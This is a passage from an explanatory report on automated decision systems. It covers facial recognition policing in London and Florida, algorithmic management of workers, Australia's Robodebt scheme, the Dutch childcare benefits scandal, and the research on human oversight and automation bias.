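Evidence that officials rarely misuse their access would largely reassure someone who cares about the probability of interference. Pettit would also want rules that the watcher cannot set aside and an independent body that enforces them. London has some of both. The police commissioner adopted a written policy in September 2024, and Holgate and Farbey (2026) reviewed it in the High Court and ruled for the police in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review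 over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court recognised clear and effective safeguards. On Pettit's account, a power that courts can really restrain is not domination, so whether the police dominate people depends largely on how far they could widen the watchlist before a judge would stop them.

### What the police gain, and from how many faces

The police argue that the cameras protect people. Safety also matters for agency, because someone who is afraid of a stalker may stop going out. In the year to September 2025, live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in London. More than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The police also report that around 80% of Londoners support the technology.

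It is less certain that the cameras reduce crime. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, police made more than 170 arrests, and crime there was 10.5% lower than in the same period the year before, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the cameras, because other things also changed between the two periods. In the county of Essex, a Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology.

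Accuracy is a separate matter. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, and the police are looking for 100 of them. The system finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags a small share of everyone else.

| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.001% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wanted people found | 90 | 90 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are wanted | about 8% | about 90% |

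Even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones when it applies to 999,900 people. Reducing the rate to 0.001% spares about 990 people a mistaken encounter with the police. The system still scans the same number of people, and nothing changes for the 90 it correctly identified.

Real systems vary in accuracy. In a test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, the software that Essex Police use found 89% of the people on the watchlist and had a false positive rate of 0.017%, or about 170 per million, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Cambridge researchers found that, at one setting, it correctly identified just over half of the people on the watchlist. London's reported rate of about 3 false alerts per million is lower than either rate in the table.

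Correct matches can also affect some groups more than others. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that neither Essex study found that the software misidentified any group too often, but both found it better at correctly identifying Black men than anyone else. Only the Cambridge researchers judged the difference statistically significant. If the difference is real, a Black man on the watchlist is more likely to be caught than a white man on it. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the 10 people in the false alerts in London were from Black ethnic backgrounds, though the police point out that the sample is very small.

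On 6 January 2026, facial recognition cameras on Ilford High Street scanned an estimated 18,285 faces in six hours, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). They produced 12 alerts, all correct, and police made seven arrests. The system also checked the identities of more than 18,000 other people without finding a match.

For most people, a false alert leads to a brief police encounter or none. Of the 10 people in London's false alerts, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. Shaun Thompson, a community worker and one of the two people who brought the court case, had a worse experience. The system mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist, so Thompson had to prove who he was even though he had done nothing. When he refused to give his fingerprints, police threatened to arrest him, according to CMS's *High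 Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

An officer beside a live camera can at least look at the person in front of them, but a search after a crime may produce the name of someone who lives hundreds of miles away. The following account of one such case comes mainly from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group. The complaint contains one side's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

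In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. A police officer used a phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently ran the photographs through facial recognition and reported a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

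The 93% figure measured how similar two numerical codes were, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect. The software is designed to return the most similar faces in its database, and if the culprit is not there, every face it returns belongs to someone else. In that sense, it may have worked as intended when it produced Dillon's name.

The investigating officer called Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer said he was convinced that Dillon was the suspect. Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had not seen the whole encounter, and she said she was completely sure that the man was Dillon.

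Her answer added very little evidence. The software had picked Dillon because he looked like the suspect, and the police had picked the other five because they looked like Dillon. So he was likely to be the closest match to the man she remembered, even if he was innocent.

Other surveillance gave reason to doubt that Dillon was the suspect. The officer had requested a search of licence plate readers, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The manager had also described the suspect as a regular customer, which would be odd for Dillon, who lived five hours away. The officer left both facts and Dillon's denial out of his application for an arrest warrant. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024.

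Police arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and had to pledge the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and his arrest record has been erased, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). People in his community still ask him about the case, and he no longer feels comfortable being friendly to children.

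The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, agrees that a match is not enough for an arrest. If an officer brought him nothing else, he said, "I would probably kick you out of my office", according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The Jacksonville Beach police's written policy described such results as "strictly investigative leads" but did not specify what further evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant.

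The ACLU knows of 15 wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs that included the software's match. Nobody knows how many cases never became public, and calculating how often searches lead to wrongful arrests would also require the total number of searches.

Better software might have spared Dillon, but it would not have helped a supermarket assistant manager whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested. A sex offender had taken two photographs from the manager's Facebook page and used them on a dating app to approach someone he believed was a 13-year-old girl. Police searched for the face in the photographs, and the software correctly identified the manager. They jailed him, and after his release on bail a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

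## How do employers use AI to control work?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. The software may be a simple program that fills a rota or an AI system that scores phone calls. When the software works as intended, any harm to workers is indirect, because the employer decides what to measure and what happens to people who fall short. These systems are harder to avoid than face scanning at an arena, because few people can do without a job.

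### One shift in a warehouse

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed the research on this kind of control and identified six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Purpose | What the employer uses software to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Direct | Show workers only certain information and allow only certain actions |
| Recommending | Direct | Prompt workers to make the choice the employer prefers |
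| Recording | Evaluate | Track fine details of their work, often in real time |
| Rating | Evaluate | Turn measurements and other people's opinions into a score or a prediction |
| Replacing | Discipline | Remove underperforming workers quickly, sometimes automatically, and find substitutes |
| Rewarding | Discipline | Give immediate benefits for approved behaviour, sometimes in the form of a game |

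Ana, an invented worker, picks orders in a warehouse that uses all six. Most of what happens to her comes from workplaces that Kellogg and colleagues describe.

An app offers Ana three start times for her shift and hides the others, so she can't tell what she is missing. Some food delivery platforms hid shifts and orders from workers in this way. A supervisor drawing up the rota might have found her another slot if she had explained that her son finishes school at three.

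In some warehouses, a handheld scanner shows workers which shelf to go to. An experienced picker could plan her own route if similar goods were stored together, but Amazon's "chaotic" storage system put goods wherever there was space. This made experience much less valuable, because workers could not use their own knowledge to find anything and were stuck when the software broke down.

Ana's scanner also tracks her work. In one large warehouse, a scanner program recorded when workers were late or searched a bin without finding the right item, and used this to score them. If a worker's score stayed lower than expected, the program alerted a manager. If a colleague put an item in the wrong bin, Ana's failed search for it could still lower her score.

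In Ana's warehouse, the manager who receives the alert can warn her or let it pass. Some platforms act without a manager's decision. Ride-hailing companies immediately deactivated drivers with low passenger ratings and acceptance rates, although the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make such decisions. Companies can also reward workers quickly, as when one gave contractors with higher scores better access to new projects.

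Ana had little say over her route, the order of her tasks or her pace during her shift. Her supervisor did not assign the shift or watch her work, and if he wants to leave her alone, he has to justify disregarding her score. A supervisor can listen to a reason that the score's designers did not anticipate, although supervisors can be petty and arguing with them may achieve nothing.

Workers who rely on their own judgement instead of the software's recommendations may lose their jobs. At a telecommunications company, salespeople on commission often disagreed with a system's advice about which customers to target, and they could not see what the advice was based on. They only pretended to follow it, and the company eventually fired many of them.

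Employers controlled work closely long before AI. Assembly lines set the pace of work in the early 20th century, and later companies relied on job descriptions, checklists and scripts. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ from these earlier methods because they cover more of what workers do, respond instantly and are harder to understand. Very small savings also become worth pursuing. At the parcel company UPS, saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million.

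### How common it is

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the broadest figures, from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. Its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports how many of them work for firms with at least one of 15 tools, from scheduling software to programs that analyse the tone of calls and emails.

| | Any tool | Tools to instruct | Tools to monitor | Tools to evaluate |
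|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes tools that do not use AI and software that collects data about workers without processing it. The number of tools per firm may be more informative. According to the OECD, 76% of managers in the United States reported ten or more, while European firms most often had three to five.

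Automatic punishment is much less common than Ana's shift might suggest. Across all six countries, 14% of managers said their firms had tools to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% for tools to reward good performance. A study for the European Parliament, EPRS (2025), likewise found that most systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, though they often make work more intense. The study also warned that EU-wide surveys measure adoption inconsistently.

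Of the managers who used the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and autonomy. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that they could not follow the software's logic (27%) and that the software did not adequately protect workers' health (27%).

Many managers in the survey felt that they had gained power, which complicates the idea that software takes power away from supervisors. Workers were not asked whether they had gained any. A manager can have more freedom to decide while the people below have less.

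### What monitoring does to workers

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people react differently to monitoring by a person and by an algorithm. In one of their four experiments, 117 people joined a video call to think up ideas for a theme park. Half believed that a research assistant was monitoring them, and half believed that an AI was, though the "AI" was an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, both groups received a message telling them to produce more ideas.

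On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the AI group rated their autonomy at 3.91 on average, compared with 4.61 in the other group. The gap was 0.70 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium to large. The AI group also came up with fewer ideas when they later worked alone (6.2 against 7.7). Almost 12% of them criticised the monitoring, while nobody in the other group did. Lower perceived autonomy seemed to explain the criticism but not the smaller number of ideas.

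An earlier version with 157 students gave similar results, as did a study in which 107 people recalled times when a person or an AI had monitored them. In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. When the employer said it would use recorded calls to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person (2.49 against 2.85). When it said it would use the same recordings only to help them improve, the difference disappeared.

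These experiments measured how free people felt, which can differ from how free they are. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace in the video game Minecraft. They asked 382 players to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

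Dong and colleagues compared human managers with an AI manager that followed rules written by people. The human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round. The AI paid 18 cents, about 40% less, but its workers felt just as fairly treated and stayed just as motivated. Workers felt unfairly treated when human managers rated them lower than they rated themselves, but a low rating from the AI affected their sense of fairness less. The researchers suggest that people are less likely to feel disrespected by a machine.

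This tolerance had a limit. When a second AI manager, trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents, players' motivation and perceived fairness fell. The players were mostly young men, worked for about 40 minutes and could not talk to each other, so the experiment can't show what would happen in a factory with a union. Still, it shows that a lack of complaints doesn't prove workers have lost nothing.

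The evidence on monitoring in general covers many more people. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, combined 70 samples. They found these correlations with monitoring (a minus sign means that monitored workers scored lower):

- job satisfaction: −0.10
- stress: 0.11
- counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working less: 0.09
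- performance: −0.01

These effects are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, so monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress (0.11² ≈ 0.012). But the correlation with stress was higher in real workplaces (0.16) than in laboratories (zero), and it was 0.27, or about 7% of the differences, where the monitoring system gave workers feedback. Software like Ana's scanner, which gives feedback throughout the day, may therefore be more stressful than the average system. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about today's AI.

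Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) analysed 94 samples with 23,461 people and also found more stress among monitored workers and no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The lack of evidence for better performance weakens the case for monitoring, since employers usually do it mainly to get more or better work.

Some studies do find benefits from monitoring. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that monitoring was associated with better performance, partly because employees felt more capable. However, they did not assign monitoring at random, so other differences between the employees or their workplaces could explain the result. Field research by Bhave also linked monitoring to better performance and to employees helping coworkers more.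 The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* suggests that these employees may have been trying to make a good impression. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a research review, found the most consistent gains in motivation for simple, repetitive tasks.

Workers may not accept the system even if it performs better. Van der Heijden (2025) reports on a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small jobs online. Those who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the system less and thought it less fair.

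### AI reaches the office

Office workers used to have some protection from surveillance because somebody had to read or listen to whatever an employer recorded. That was already changing in 2020, when Kellogg and colleagues described software that judged the mood of team chats. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), AI can now combine employees' survey comments, chats, metadata and behaviour in a single view. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, an organisation that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that employers can use such "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict what they will do.

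In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, told staff about a program that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements and occasionally took screenshots, so that AI agents could learn how people use computers. Employees could not opt out at first. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports that Meta also planned to cut a tenth of its workforce from 20 May, and that its chief technology officer expected agents to take over most of the work. Some employees therefore feared they were training their own replacements.

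According to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (Mathur, 2026), Meta tracked its employees' activity to collect data for AI, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the program. In June, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes while they did something sensitive. It suspended the program only after an engineer discovered that the recordings, including private conversations, were accessible across the company.

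Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* reports that Meta had promised to use the data only for training models and to keep it from managers. The leak was a security failure that better access controls could have prevented, but those controls would not have let workers refuse the tracking. Meta has since indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned.

Other companies monitor whether employees use AI at all. In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began counting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and said it would consider their use of the tools in promotion decisions. Staff in 12 European countries were exempt. Two people familiar with the policy doubted that the tools were any good, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). The policy gives an experienced consultant a reason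 to open a tool even if she knows she works better without it.

IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a September 2025 survey in which 58% of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use AI. It also mentions a report that Meta's performance review system would track developers' AI use. Meta replied that it assesses the impact of their work with AI, not how much they use it.

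Counting log-ins can work against employers too. A security chief told IT Brew that employees may use AI improperly just to get a good review. Amazon had a leaderboard based on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The publication Human Resources Director treats the leaderboard's failure as a warning against rewarding volume. By July 2026, some employers were reconsidering their incentives for using AI as their AI bills arrived, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

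### What employers gain, and what workers get in return

Employers say, with some justification in each case, that these systems can make work safer, treat people more consistently, reduce favouritism and let workers choose their hours.

Safety is perhaps the most convincing reason for monitoring workers. Uber has used data on braking and acceleration to suggest that drivers rest, and a location tracker can help rescuers find someone after an accident. But in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), a digital rights campaigner says that some workers say timing their tasks contributes to injuries. A sensor that detects tiredness protects a worker if her employer lets her stop, but it may only alert her to tiredness she already feels if the employer still expects the same number of parcels.

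In Dong's experiment, the rule-following AI was consistent, but its ratings led to lower pay for almost everyone who was good at the game. It rated 88% of performances as intermediate and only 1% as advanced. Human managers rated 46% as advanced, which may have been generous, since only 31% of workers put themselves in that category. There was no objective standard for determining which ratings were right.

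In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought that algorithmic tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to think that the tools made no difference or increased it. A rating system can replace a manager's prejudices with those of customers, who have less reason to be careful because nobody holds them to account. But a worker whose boss has favourites may reasonably prefer the software.

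Gig workers can choose when to log on, which is valuable to someone with a child or a second job, but the choice can be less free than it appears. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, hid the profiles of people who had not worked for 30 days, so a freelancer who took a month off could return to find that clients could no longer see her profile. Uber penalised drivers for rejecting rides.

Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was open and less invasive. An employer that wants the benefits of monitoring can therefore avoid some of its drawbacks by collecting less data and explaining its purpose. In *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a small field study, 17 people combined records of their computer activity with their own reports and had privacy controls over the process. The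 study warns that measured and self-reported productivity can diverge, so neither should replace the other.

### If every rating were accurate

Many of the losses in this section do not depend on errors. Accurate ratings would still prevent some injustices, such as Ana losing points for a colleague's mistake or a driver losing his account because of a prejudiced passenger.

Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, saw patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and often needed an interpreter to speak with them. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long, she told the Associated Press. Her account does not suggest that the recorded times were wrong. She went on medical leave, tried to help organise a union and says the employer then dismissed her.

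A rating can only be accurate relative to some standard, and the employer sets that standard. Allowing for interpreters and difficult cases, instead of rating the pharmacist on minutes alone, might have helped. But if the clinic wanted more appointments and would accept shorter ones, even a perfect rating would have counted against a pharmacist who thought her patients needed longer, and she would have lost the power to act on her professional judgement.

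More accurate measurement could even increase the pressure. A supervisor who checks on Ana twice a day cannot tell whether she spent a minute catching her breath. With a perfect scanner, the employer could detect that minute and raise the target to remove it.

Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers logged 121 instances in which nine monitoring platforms sent workers' data to outside companies, including Meta. This sharing invades workers' privacy just as much when the data is accurate, and accurate data is probably more useful to the companies that receive it.

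Workers can also lose bargaining power. Dong and colleagues argue that auditors should check whether AI managers weaken the social reactions that help limit exploitation, as well as whether they are accurate. An underpaid worker who blames her boss may complain, find allies or leave. If she sees the same wage as the result of a neutral calculation, she may do none of these things, even though her employer chose the formula.

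## What happens when public authorities organise decisions around automated systems?

People cannot choose a different tax office or benefits agency, whereas a worker can sometimes leave an employer whose software treats her badly. Public authorities also have powers most employers lack, such as keeping someone's tax refund or forcing the sale of their home. Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have examined what happened when authorities used such powers based on automated checks.

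### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, into what went wrong. What follows draws mainly on her overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office only had totals from employers, often for a whole year. For years the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared these totals with what people had declared. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that this produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They checked the file, contacted the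 person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

Under Robodebt, the department planned 783,000 reviews in one year. Software sent each person a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their fortnightly income.

Suppose Leah earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then leaves her job to study. In this invented example, the student benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing while studying and reports this correctly.

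| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight while studying | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight while studying | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit received over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The A$50 comes from 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), and the debt is 13 times the A$450 difference. Robodebt often added a 10% penalty, which would bring Leah's bill to A$6,435.

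Leah owes money only because the rule assigns half of her wages to months when she earned none. The tax office's figure for her yearly income is right, and the software, which has not learned anything from data, does the arithmetic correctly.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a year before she began studying. Most people's earnings were too irregular for averaging to work. Among people on youth payments who had earnings, under 3% had a stable income over the year, and the share was no higher than 10% in any group, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Glenn found that averaging worked in some people's favour but overstated the debts of others.

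People had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for periods five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since closed. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In early trials only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could expect to use averaging on most of the rest. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

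Someone who wanted to appeal to a tribunal therefore first had to work out what the department had done. Some people did, and several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed each ruling in that case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

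Other checks failed too. Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2018 outside solicitors wrote a draft opinion that the law did not allow averaging, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, shortly before it settled Amato's court case.

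The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people affected by Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for an inquiry into the scheme, put the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

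Holmes blamed officials as well as the arithmetic. She found that they had rushed the scheme, gone to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and in some cases colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that income would be assessed as before.

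### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt charged people debts based on income they never had. The Dutch tax authority could often point to a real error, but it took back a whole year's childcare allowance over small errors. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, called this the "all or nothing" approach.

Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in allowance and should have contributed €1,500, but paid only €1,300. Because she was €200 short, the tax authority would demand the full €10,000 back. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they would refuse her a personal repayment plan, and she would owe about €417 a month for two years. If she could not pay, they could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

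Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system included software that learned from data. A model trained on correct and incorrect applications used several dozen indicators to select suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found the model discriminatory because it used applicants' nationality. The inquiry's remit did not cover this, so its report is not a full account of the discrimination.

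Officials also stopped payments to groups of parents who used childcare organisations suspected of fraud, sometimes before investigating any of them individually. The parents then had to show that their records were in order. A fairer model would have changed who came under suspicion, but a mother who was €200 short would still have owed €10,000 if officials checked her file.

The law had no hardship clause to allow exceptions in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet rejected it, in effect on the grounds that an office making so many payments had to run like a machine. Courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, and the inquiry concluded that the courts had applied the law more harshly than it required. When the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017,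 the minister who soon took over regarded the matter as an isolated case.

The Dutch authorities labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl (2021), and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It had promised each affected family at least €30,000. The true number of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents received compensation without really being victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC based its report on internal documents and seven people closely involved. If its figure is right, far fewer parents were victims than received compensation.

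The inquiry blamed parliament and the cabinet for an inflexible law, the tax authority for how it applied that law, and the courts for failing to protect people. A second inquiry found that digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help to complete forms, while tougher fraud laws increased the penalties for their mistakes. Hundreds of children were taken from their parents as a result of the scandal, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

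### Savings targets and locked results

Both governments had financial reasons not to look closely at individual cases. Robodebt's savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, since every phone call or enquiry to an employer cost money. Managers at the Dutch tax authority had a reason to find errors but not to forgive them, because the authority received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

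An official who sees that a result is wrong may still be unable to change it. Since November 2025, assessors in Australia have interviewed older people who need care at home and entered their answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets each person's funding, and another sets their place in the queue. Funding has eight levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. The health department insists that the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, HelloCare (2025) reports.

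Officials formally decide the funding level but must follow the methods in the rules, according to internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Guidance from May 2025 had allowed assessors to adjust the results, but the government removed that power before the program began.

One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her considerable needs. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes her case and the October 2026 report of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who found the department's management of the system unreasonable. He wants the law to let assessors replace the algorithm's results when appropriate. He did not test whether those results were clinically sound, so his report cannot show how often they are wrong.

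*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, answered earlier criticism by saying that the algorithm relies on what assessors record and does not replace their input. That is true, but it does not help an assessor who has recorded everything correctly and still thinks the result is wrong. Since the summer, the government has let assessors refer such results to the department. Anderson doubts this is enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027.

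### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system causes harm, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and those who chose it.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The police disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers did investigate carelessly, but they had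 not chosen the software.

In the benefits scandals, much of the blame first fell on people who had even less control than the officials. Robodebt's penalty implied that people like Leah had failed to report their income, and Dutch officials accused parents of malice. The inquiries later placed responsibility much higher up, but the consequences for individuals have been limited. Of the people Holmes referred to Australia's anti-corruption commission, it judged only two to be corrupt, and no prosecution followed, according to On Line Opinion's *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*.

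### What automation can improve

Giving officials more discretion does not always help the people they decide about. Green, who is highly critical of government algorithms, cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. American judges often overrule algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which puts more people in jail. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A defendant might reasonably prefer a fixed rule to this kind of discretion.

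Better computer systems can also prevent some of the harm caused by late checks. Until 2011, the Dutch tax authority's systems were so poor that it could verify claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. Its new system let it check more applications before paying, which can spare parents an unexpected debt, but some honest parents had to wait longer for their money.

Data matching could also widen access by finding people who receive less than they are entitled to. Robodebt's designers set out to recover money, so they had little reason to use it that way.

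### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Many governments try to combine an algorithm's consistency with a person's flexibility by requiring human oversight. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must be free to use their own judgement, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

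Green argues that none of these approaches to human oversight offers reliable protection. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every result. Officials who are free to disagree with an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, and explanations of its output can make people trust it even when it is wrong. Oversight is also inherently difficult because agencies usually adopt an algorithm in the belief that it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making people feel safe about an algorithm that an agency should not be using.

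One reason reviewers miss mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted errors.

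Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. The second group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% in the first group). A small bonus for the best performers made no difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. Robodebt's central error was of this harder kind, so a clerk who checked the sums in Leah's case would have found them correct.

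Online workers may be worse reviewers than professionals because they have little at stake. A review of earlier research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found that experts showed weaker automation bias, or none, when they did tasks from their own work.

More recent experiments suggest that training reduces people's tendency to accept wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In 29 others, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make them adopt the AI's wrong answers more often, but when they did so under pressure, their errors were larger. *What is Human in Judgment?*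 (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task. In both groups, people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice at most 9% of the time.

A rate of 7% or 9% does not measure the share of the AI's mistakes that people missed. It also excludes cases where someone had no opinion before seeing the output, which is common in a busy office.

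Results can also change with practice and procedure. Green cites a study of London police who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But the police say officers recognised all 10 of London's more recent false alerts as false.

### When review works

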